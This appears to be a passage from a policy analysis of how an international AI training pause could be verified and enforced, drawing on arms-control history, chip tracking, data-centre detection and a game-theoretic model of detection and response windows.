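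The bargaining example in the previous section can be used to estimate how much compensation the inspected party needs. If inspectors would learn enough to cut that party's chance of winning a contest from 0.6 to 0.5, the shortfall is 0.4, and the party should receive that much before the inspectors arrive. It may need less for information that soon goes out of date. The position of a mobile launcher may be useless to an attacker by the next day, while the layout of a bunker can stay useful for decades.

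A government with good satellites and spies needs fewer inspections, so it can trade away some of its demands for access. A less well-informed government has to insist on access or make concessions to get it. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that even the better-informed side has a reason to want some inspection, because it can show allies and rivals what it learned through a treaty without exposing its own intelligence sources. A government that wants others to join in punishing a violation will need evidence it can share.

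Offering inspectors access in exchange for a reward works only if the other side can and will deliver the reward. Resolution 687 offered Iraq trade in return for verifiable disarmament, but the United States could veto any Security Council decision to allow that trade. A government in Iraq's position should find out who can block the reward and try to get part of it as each set of sites opens.

### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

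Almost any military technology has civilian uses, and this affects how much inspectors need to see. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) distinguish between how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which they call distinguishability, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which they call integration. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also highly integrated, that closer look reveals more about the country's other military and economic activities.

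Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies and examined attempts to limit them.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spies and satellites or on restricted visits |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites from 1970: almost no agreements |

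Nuclear weapons can be controlled even though the technology for making them is hard to distinguish from civilian technology. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments accept this because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of their armed forces, so inspecting them reveals little about those forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspection would assure the Soviet Union that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

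Satellites, by contrast, became harder to limit through arms control. By the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and businesses were coming to depend on satellites. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was civilian but struggled to prove it. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They place five technologies in this zone and found only one arms control agreement covering any of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems.

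The superpowers failed to freeze their missile numbers in 1964 but agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, since by then the Soviets kept missiles in hardened silos and launched space rockets from large, well-known sites. Both changes probably helped, because American analysts needed satellites to see the silos. Negotiators can use the second explanation, though, since the parties can agree to build or house items covered by the limits so that they look different from their civilian equivalents.

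Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to face insurmountable difficulties, because inspectors would need access to the inner workings of systems that governments and companies will use for almost everything. Their evidence is less directly relevant to an AI pause. A pause would restrict large training runs whatever their purpose, so inspectors wouldn't have to tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe also left components such as microprocessors out of their data. They say most of the excluded technologies would have belonged in the dead zone and that states have never agreed to limit them, though they think such limits offered little benefit. A pause therefore depends on whether inspectors can count and monitor chips without learning what else the owner does with them.

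One proposed alternative is to regulate what states do with a technology instead of what they possess. Its proponents admit that the injured side could then respond only after the damage was done. That would be too late for a government that fears a single decisive breakout.

### When rivals accept intrusive inspection

Governments sometimes accept inspectors from a rival they distrust. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) catalogues about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713 and examines when governments make them and how much monitoring they include. She attributes both to political change inside the rival state, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest, which makes observers less sure of their earlier beliefs about its intentions.

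The effect of this depends on what they believed before. If they expected the rival to cooperate, they may have relied on an informal understanding, and now hedge by writing it down with light monitoring. If they expected the rival to cheat, they had no agreement, and may now risk one if it comes with intensive inspection.

Suppose a government gains 10 from an agreement if its rival is honest, loses 20 if the rival cheats undetected, and loses nothing if it catches the cheating in time. Inspectors raise the share of cheating it catches from 20 to 80 per cent, but it loses 2 by admitting the rival's inspectors in return.

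| Chance that the rival would cheat | Value without inspectors | Value with inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −13.4 | −4.6 |
| 50% | −3 | 1 |
| 10% | 7.4 | 6.6 |

If the government thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the rival would cheat, no agreement is worth signing. At 50 per cent, it gains from an agreement only if it has inspectors, and at 10 per cent it does slightly better without them. Intrusive terms therefore make sense once the government is less certain that the rival would cheat, even if it isn't confident that the rival is honest.

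Vaynman opens with the INF negotiations, when American officials were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and Soviet advisers were studying President Reagan's troubles at home. She thinks both governments' doubts probably helped them agree. Political change can also make an agreement less likely to last, since the next leader may reverse it. A negotiator should have inspection terms drafted before a rival's politics shift, and shouldn't expect the opportunity to last long.

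### Limiting what inspectors learn

Negotiators can try to get more evidence of compliance for each secret they expose. Each way of doing so has a cost.

Under managed access, inspectors enter a site, but the host may cover equipment or keep them to an agreed route if it answers their questions another way. The INF sensor worked on this principle. The Korean Armistice instead confined inspectors to designated ports of entry, and a 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could visit. Such limits give the host places to hide things, and American officials knew that the Soviets could conceal some violations under the INF terms. A covered object also arouses suspicion, so the agreement should list what a host may cover and what it must show instead.

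Sampling means visiting a random selection of sites. If inspectors choose 20 of 100 declared sites each year and one contains a violation, they have a 20 per cent chance of visiting that site in the first year and about a 67 per cent chance over five years. If five sites contain violations, the chance of visiting at least one of them is about 68 per cent in the first year. Sampling exposes fewer secrets and makes large violations risky, but it is slow to find small ones, and inspectors who visit only declared sites will never find an undeclared site. A party that a violation could badly hurt within months can't rely on sampling alone.

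Neutral inspectors could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state is complying. Both sides have to trust them to report cheating and to keep everything else secret. UNSCOM, a United Nations body, lost that trust. Keiger (2006), comparing Iraq with Germany in the 1920s, considers it crucial that the inspectors in both countries lacked their own sources of intelligence. When inspectors depend on tips from national agencies, those agencies can use them for their own ends. An independent body needs its own analysts and equipment, and the parties must fund these years before they know whether the body works.

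Counting rules define a limit in terms of something outsiders can see. Negotiators might limit missile launchers instead of warheads, or assume that every missile of a given type carries the most warheads that type has ever carried in tests. The parties then need fewer inspection visits, but they limit what is easy to count, and each can improve whatever the rules don't cover. A broader ban can also make counting easier. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the interwar powers could have stopped making all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that nobody had to inspect car factories for tank production. The economic cost would probably have been unacceptable. An AI pause that covers civilian training runs would similarly deprive the parties of whatever benefits those runs would have brought.

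## Checking an AI pause: what can be verified and what must be opened

Inspectors of an AI pause would have to account for existing chips, track new ones from the factory, confirm that declared data centres do only what their owners declare, and search for undeclared data centres. They could start counting chips almost immediately, but checking what the chips are computing requires equipment that engineers haven't finished. Smaller hidden data centres are also harder to find.

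### Accounting for the chips that already exist

Each government would declare how many AI chips it has on its territory and where they are. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that this could start immediately if governments allowed the visits.

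The host reveals the number and location of its chips, and visitors see some of the building and its guards. A commercial operator may not mind this much, but an intelligence agency would, which is one reason Harack recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

Chips could also prove their location remotely. A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds proves the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The check requires no site visit and reveals only the chip's rough location. But the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. Scher and Thiergart think the method would need better protection against tampering, either in new chips or in an extra processor beside each old one.

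Inspectors also need sales records to check whether the declarations are complete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to specific companies and another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Epoch had located the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million chips, or 5 per cent, unaccounted for. Epoch worked from public sources, so governments with access to company and customs records should do better.

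Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites, so a search for one very large building could miss a violation.

### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

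Inspectors would register each chip at the factory and check it again after testing, after packaging and when a monitored data centre installs it. Governments would block shipments anywhere else by default, and would shut any factory whose output the inspectors couldn't follow. Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures would be technically sufficient today. They consider a secret factory for leading AI chips currently infeasible, and if tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether.

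Manufacturers treat each factory's output and customers as commercial secrets, and inspectors would learn both. China would probably also have to reveal how well its chip industry is doing under American export controls.

Once tracking works, the stock of hidden chips can't grow much, so inspectors have to search thoroughly only when the agreement begins. Every month of production before tracking works adds to the chips they will have to find. Chips could still be stolen in transit, which matters more if a few hundred are enough for a violation.

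### Checking what declared data centres do

A pause might ban large training runs but let data centres keep running models for customers. The same chips can do both, so inspectors have to know what the chips are computing. Owners will want to hide much of this, including their models, their customers' data and any military work.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. They believe that each could be sufficient by itself if fully developed, and that a combination would cover the weaknesses of any one. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed.

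| Method | How it would work | Readiness | What the host exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps traces of its activity for confidential analysis | Some features are already common, but they have severe security problems and insecure chips may need replacing | Potentially everything the chip does, if confidentiality fails |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but still have to design and build suitable devices | Traffic that may contain models and customers' data |
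| Sensors and reruns | Power meters help estimate total computation, and trusted machines rerun some declared jobs | Has unsolved technical problems | Power use, and the code and data of the jobs rerun |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Close to ready | What staff know about the matters covered |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Close to ready | What staff reveal under questioning |
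| National intelligence | Each government collects its own evidence | In use for other purposes | Whatever the other side's agencies can obtain |

Methods that rely on people are the closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that picks loyal staff and limits how many people know. Technical methods could be much more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

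Several of these methods serve what researchers call compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can show how it used 7 million, 200,000 remain unexplained. At half the H100's maximum speed, that is 3.6 × 10²³ operations, so three such months would be enough to hide a training run above the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose. Lower ceilings require more exact accounts, since with a ceiling of 10²⁷ the same gap would have to persist for more than 200 years to hide a run above the limit.

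To test the accounts, inspectors can rerun a sample of the declared jobs and compare the results. If they pick 1 per cent of jobs at random and the operator has falsified 300, they have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false job. But they need to rerun the jobs on a computer that both sides trust. The host will worry that a computer supplied by the inspecting side copies secrets, and the inspectors will doubt results from one supplied by the host. Harack proposes using a data centre that both governments have verified to run computations that don't reveal their contents. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

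In a cruder method that doesn't require looking at the code, inspectors could group chips into small clusters, say 128 each, and physically restrict how much data goes in or out of each cluster. Text answers take up very little data, but chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous updates. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes about 28 hours, and a normal training run needs many thousands of updates. Scher and Thiergart find this method promising because it requires only minor changes to existing technology. Its main weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication between chips.

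Limits on totals alone may not be enough either. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya doesn't expect inspectors to be able to rely only on figures such as the total computation used for a model or the split between training and use.

Estimates differ on when all this could be ready. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A's monitoring technology would take one or two years. Harack finds that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Harack deliberately assumes a hard case, in which training across scattered sites works well, algorithms improve quickly, and inspectors must check even secret military uses without exposing them. The shorter estimate may be right for a narrower agreement, but a negotiator who needs protection against a state shouldn't rely on it until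 outside experts have tried to defeat the equipment. Money doesn't seem to be the obstacle. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and the extra cost of each new data centre at 0.1 to 1 per cent.

Governments that want a pause sooner can switch off any chips they can't monitor. Inspectors then only have to confirm that the power is off, without learning anything about models or customers. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because once every chip is in a monitored facility, the operator can cut power to the whole facility from a single point. A stricter pause is therefore easier to verify and exposes fewer secrets, but the owners lose the income and services the chips would have provided.

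### Looking for undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and found that the proposals focused most on monitoring declared sites. They argue that finding undeclared sites is the part of hardware control most likely to fail.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size, so analysts can usually recognise it in satellite images. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling that looks like that of many ordinary commercial buildings. A site with 100 fits entirely in a 12-metre container. Smaller data centres are also much more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

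The table shows their findings alongside the time a hidden site would need to reach three proposed ceilings, with chips running at half the H100's maximum speed. Scher and colleagues propose 10²⁴ operations, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes 10²⁵. The third, 10²⁷, is the highest ceiling in the eight proposals.

| H100s at the site | If nobody conceals it | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
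|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly findable | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | Hard to find | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years |
| 100 | Little to distinguish it | 8 months | 6 years | 630 years |

In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as the training it forbids needs more than about 10,000 H100s. The 10²⁷ ceiling roughly meets that condition, since a smaller site would need more than six years to exceed it. The 10²⁴ ceiling doesn't, because a site of 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed it in less than a month. An agreement with such a low ceiling has to rely on an almost complete count of chips.

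These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the largest would be difficult to conceal.

The 10,000 figure rests on thin evidence from one open-source analysis, which used software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies may do much better, particularly if they combine images with electricity records and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out the legal and commercial obstacles to inspection, which might block it before the technical ones do.

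### How many chips Plan A expects to miss

In Plan A, inspectors trace existing chips through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A expects this to locate 98.5 per cent of them. Its median estimate is that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute, and that an American one could probably divert a similar amount.

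The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. The missing 1.5 per cent is all the chips that tracing fails to find, some of which presumably belong to small firms and universities that aren't hiding anything. The 0.5 per cent is what one government could secretly gather, which would be a third of the missing chips. The scenario itself assumes a smaller share, with a covert project that has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in early 2029, or 0.25 per cent of the world's total of about 200 million.

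Monitoring 98.5 per cent of the world's chips would not guarantee that the United States was monitoring at least 98.5 per cent of China's, although Astral Codex Ten infers the second from the first. China has about 5.5 per cent of the world's chips, according to Epoch's figures. If that share still held and all the missing chips were Chinese, inspectors would be missing more than a quarter of China's total. Even the median covert project, at 0.5 per cent of world compute, would hold about 9 per cent of China's total. American and Chinese negotiators should each ask for a separate estimate of how much the other country could hide.

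Half a per cent of Epoch's 20.2 million chips is about 100,000, the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out. Plan A is more optimistic about tracing chips, since 1.5 per cent would leave about 300,000 missing, compared with Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure of a million. Plan A can be right only if governments open records that Epoch couldn't see.

*Additional research for Plan A* describes the modelling of covert projects as a best guess, with substantial uncertainty and different intuitions within the team. One of the plan's authors puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force the other parties to act, at about 20 per cent.

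### How much research to open

A covert project can do more with its chips if it can read everyone else's research. Plan A would still publish nearly all training code and algorithms, both to let outside experts judge whether systems were safe and to prevent companies from hiding a breakthrough. One of its authors has estimated how much progress would reach covert projects under three policies. The figures are personal judgments, partly based on the team's earlier estimates, not measurements.

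| Policy | Algorithms and data that leak | Trained models that leak | Total progress that covert projects can use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly all code and algorithms, but guard the models | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Let selected auditors work in isolation and pass out agreed findings | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Keep the auditors isolated and let almost nothing out | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

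The author's own table heads the column for algorithms and data "defended", but the totals only work if it shows what leaks. The calculation gives equal weight to two sources of progress:

*total leaked = 0.5 × algorithms and data leaked + 0.5 × models leaked*

The total for the most open policy is half of 67 plus half of 10, or about 38 per cent. The equal weights are also a guess. If algorithms and data accounted for 80 per cent of progress, the totals would be about 56, 38 and 11 per cent, and publishing everything would look considerably more dangerous.

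Inspectors need public research when a pause allows some development and someone has to decide which systems are safe, but not to count chips or confirm that a site is switched off. A government whose main fear is covert projects should therefore prefer a pause with simple limits and closed research, and accept that outsiders will know less about the systems that remain in use.

### Why the checks weaken over time

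If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a system that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in a little over four years. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could then train it in 23 days, instead of the six years it would need today.

Better chips also make the search harder. Satellites detect large sites mainly by their cooling, which depends on the site's power use. If new chips do twice as much work for the same power, a 10-megawatt site can hold the equivalent of 20,000 H100s and look no different from outside. This helps a covert project only if it can get the new chips, so tracking chips from the factory becomes more important as they improve.

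Inspectors must also account for a larger share of chips as the total number grows. To rule out a hidden stock equal to 100,000 H100s, they would have to account for 99.5 per cent of chips if the total were 20 million, and 99.95 per cent if it were 200 million.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly lower the ceiling on computation as tests show that developers can reach a known level of performance with less. This keeps the rule aimed at the same capabilities, but it also extends the rule to smaller sites, which inspectors have the most trouble finding. Restricting research would let the ceiling fall more slowly, but it would require more intrusive inspection.

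Plan A aims to get most of its permitted AI progress from more chips rather than better algorithms, because data centres are easier to guard than ideas. This gives inspectors more chips to account for. Plan A expects verification to improve enough by 2040, partly through better lie detection, for inspectors to be very confident that no covert project exists. That forecast relies on technology nobody has built yet, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse lie detectors.

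### What a count of chips leaves out

Some critics object that counting hardware doesn't show what a government intends or what its researchers are learning. A commenter on *AI 2040* argues that limiting giant computing clusters would gain time but might not prevent extinction by itself, because researchers could keep exchanging ideas.

The usual reply is that ideas aren't enough, because developers need large amounts of computation to train a powerful model and often to test whether an idea works. Harack adds that chips are much easier to control than algorithms or data because they are physical objects. A government that wants to cheat is less dangerous if it can't gather enough chips.

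This reply is convincing while dangerous systems need a lot of computation. It is weaker if researchers discover how to build them with much less, and a pause that leaves research unrestricted gives them years to look. Several proposals therefore include monitoring where AI researchers work and interviewing them. This could reveal a covert project that satellites would miss, but it subjects people who may have done nothing wrong to lasting surveillance. One Plan A author opposes surveillance of researchers even to prevent algorithms from leaking to covert projects.

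A government's suspicions and aims also affect how it reads the evidence. Suppose a data centre declared 50,000 chips and inspectors find 49,200. The other 800 may have failed and gone to a scrap dealer, or they may be at a hidden site. A government that suspects its rival will assume they are hidden, while one that wants to save the agreement may accept a poor excuse. The parties can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on how many chips normally fail, what proof of disposal an owner must keep, and how large a discrepancy entitles inspectors to search elsewhere.

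## Judging whether a violation can be answered in time

A government that catches its rival cheating still has to respond. Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation analyst who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 Foreign Affairs article. American debate at the time was mostly about how to detect secret nuclear tests. As Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé argued that even a very high chance of detection wouldn't deter a government that expected to prevent or tolerate the response.

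In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), an earlier RAND memorandum, Iklé listed four consequences that a violator might fear: the reaction of world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would worry cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop them if they interfered with policies it cared about more than a past violation.

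Restoring the military balance has a different weakness, which Iklé described from the cheat's perspective as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The cheat gains if nobody responds, and only returns to its position before the agreement if the victim rearms. Iklé therefore wanted governments to show that they would do more than restore the balance, by spending more on defence and risking a more intense arms race.

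This is too pessimistic about some agreements, because a violator loses whatever it gained from the agreement if both sides return to the earlier situation. A threat to rearm can deter a government that gains a lot from mutual restraint, but it does little to deter one that signed reluctantly or has since lost interest.

Other countries may not help punish a violation. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern governments had shown little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments had shown little in Iraq's, because those violations didn't threaten them. Many allies also distrusted American evidence after the Reagan administration failed to substantiate its claim that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. A country should therefore plan first for a response it can carry out alone.

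### Finding a violation before it matters

During the Cold War, American officials asked whether a treaty allowed "effective verification". At the Senate hearings on the INF Treaty, former ambassador Paul Nitze said this meant that the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond effectively and deny the other side any benefit from it (quoted by Hafemeister in *Presidential Report to the Congress*).

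Under this standard, inspectors may miss small violations. In 1978 the Carter administration conceded to the Senate that some cheating might go undetected under the next strategic arms treaty. It maintained that the United States would discover, in time to respond, any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*. But small violations can add up. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

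To apply the standard, a government must estimate how long a violation takes to become significant, how long it will need to find and confirm the violation, and how long its response will take. Confirmation can take years. In 1987 six American agencies split evenly over whether Soviet nuclear tests had probably exceeded a treaty limit on their size. President Reagan accused the Soviets of a "likely" violation. After measurements at the Soviet test site in 1988, President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, believes politics influenced the original finding.

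Rules that preserve a country's own means of response can also make a rival's breakout easier. In the START talks on long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides agreed to count a bomber armed with bombs and short-range missiles as one warhead, however many it carried. This helped the United States keep enough weapons for deterrence despite the cuts. But in a paper the State Department later published, American officials asked whether they were putting their own flexibility ahead of verification and limits on a Soviet breakout.

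### How long a rival needs to catch up

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 working paper by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the same reasoning to an AI pause. It models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge the leader has developed. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month.

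If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it and must rely increasingly on its own slower research. In Gan's example, the follower therefore needs 12 months to erase a six-month lead. If it breaks out secretly during a pause, the leader can restart while still ahead only if

*detection delay + restart delay < catch-up time*

Suppose a violator needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, inspectors need five months to find the breakout, and the leader then needs two months to restart. The leader restarts after seven months, before the violator catches up. Gan measures the response window as the catch-up time minus the restart delay, which in this case gives inspectors ten months to find the breakout.

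The leader gets more time if the follower has fewer chips or learns less from the leader. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a secret project without 44 per cent of the follower's chips would lose only a quarter of its own research speed. That would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader would lengthen it to 14.9.

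Inspection can help even when it doesn't catch anyone, because it forces a cheat to work with fewer resources. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) uses a framework that includes both the chance of detection and this effect on the value of evasion. Publishing research has the opposite effect. Plan A's policy of releasing nearly all training code and algorithms would probably speed up diffusion and leave the injured side less time to respond.

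### How much monitoring would deter a breakout

Having time to respond doesn't by itself make the other side comply. Gan therefore adds a game in which each country chooses whether to pause or advance. Each values its survival at 1 and full control of advanced AI at a further 4. Its payoff is

*(1 − chance of catastrophe) × (1 + 4 × its share of control) − cost*

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Its share of control | Cost | Payoff |
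|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | half | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other doesn't respond | 20% | all | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | half | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while the other breaks out | 20% | none | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The race is each country's outside option, like the contest in the earlier bargaining model. A country that discovers the other's breakout gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting, so its threat to restart is credible.

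A country gets 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from breaking out without a response, and 1.0 from breaking out if the other side finds out in time and restarts. It therefore gains 0.7 by breaking out if there is no response, but being caught in time reduces its payoff by 2.2. It is deterred once its chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent.

This also shows that Iklé's objection to restorative measures is right when a country barely prefers the pause to the race. Restarting only returns both countries to the race, but that deters them here because each values the pause 1.5 more than the race. If the pause were worth 1.2 to a country instead of 2.5, deterring it would require about a 91 per cent chance of catching it.

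Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover an ongoing breakout. If discoveries come at random, the chance of at least one within a window of *W* months is 1 − e^(−*mW*). A 32 per cent chance over 12 months requires an *m* of about 0.032, at which inspectors would take an average of 31 months to discover a breakout.

Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m* in the example. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause, so *m* can't exceed about 0.056. Let *T* be the payoff from a breakout without a response, *C* the payoff when both pause, *R* the payoff from a race, and *k* the cost of a unit of monitoring. When the two countries have the same payoffs and costs, an agreement is possible if

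*ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ W ≤ (C − R) ÷ k*

The left side is the least monitoring that deters a breakout, and the right side is the most that either country will pay for. With Gan's numbers, the two are equal when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, monitoring that would deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth. If the countries are unequal, the agreement needs enough monitoring to deter the one more tempted to break out, but no more than the one with less to gain will pay for.

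Gan assumes that the leader will certainly restart once doing so is worthwhile. If the follower expects the leader to hesitate, deterring the follower requires a higher chance of detection. Even if the countries spent their entire gain on monitoring, the chance of detection over 12 months would be only about 49 per cent. To be deterred, the follower would then have to believe there was at least a 65 per cent chance that the leader would restart.

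### Why the window shrinks during a pause that everyone keeps

Both countries can stop advancing their AI systems but keep buying chips. Gan assumes their compute doubles every six months. A secret project that starts a year into the pause has the same six-month gap to close as one that started on the first day, but it has four times as much compute. Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, its own research is twice as fast.

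The leader has less time to respond, even though its visible advantage hasn't changed. The table follows Gan's example, in which the leader can restart immediately.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | What remains of its gain of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
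| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

After 18.9 months, the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months, and from then on neither country would willingly pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, when a new breakout could no longer succeed before the planned 36-month pause ended. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries couldn't make an agreement.

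An inspection standard that is adequate at the start can fail later. If a treaty requires inspectors to find violations within a year, they can take ten months and still comply. But a breakout that began at month 12 would succeed after 8.61 months, before those inspectors found it.

A slower restart has the same effect as slower detection. If the leader needs one month to restart, the agreement stops being supportable at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9. A two-month restart brings that date forward to month 10.9, and if restarting takes more than about five months, the agreement fails from the first day. A government that dismantles its data centres or lets its research teams disperse may therefore lose the ability to enforce the pause, even if it could eventually rebuild them.

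Slowing the growth of compute would keep the agreement supportable for longer. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would become unsupportable after 10.9 months. If the compute available to a secret project didn't grow at all, the catch-up time in Gan's model would stay constant. Tracking new chips from the factory could help prevent that growth without stopping all chip production, because a cheater would have to divert chips to benefit from the new supply.

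The agreement can also last longer if it becomes more valuable. Gan considers a term requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In his example, this reduces the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 6.8 per cent when both countries comply, and the agreement remains supportable until month 25.5.

Rivals that are closer together have less time to answer a violation. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. The two couldn't make an agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring, but they could at half that cost. If they were also equal in capability, a side that cheated would be ahead immediately. An agreement could then work only if the cheating side needed a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage.

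### How far to trust the dates

The dates depend heavily on numbers Gan chose. He says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and he doesn't present them as measurements of the United States and China. His result that growing compute shortens the window is more reliable than the 18.9-month figure.

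That date also doesn't show how long Plan A would last, because Gan's example freezes development when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, while Plan A would begin its five-year pause later, at roughly the level of top human experts. A secret project might advance at a very different speed from that level.

In the model, monitoring that is just enough to deter a rational government from cheating also gives little protection if deterrence fails. A government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. If the countries spent their whole gain from the agreement on monitoring, it would still succeed about 51 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. A government that couldn't survive a successful breakout therefore shouldn't accept monitoring that is only enough to deter one.

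Gan treats monitoring only as an expense and leaves out the transparency-security trade-off, which could make a country refuse inspections it could easily afford. He also assumes every finding is true, but inspectors sometimes raise false alarms, and a government that worries about them will take longer to act.

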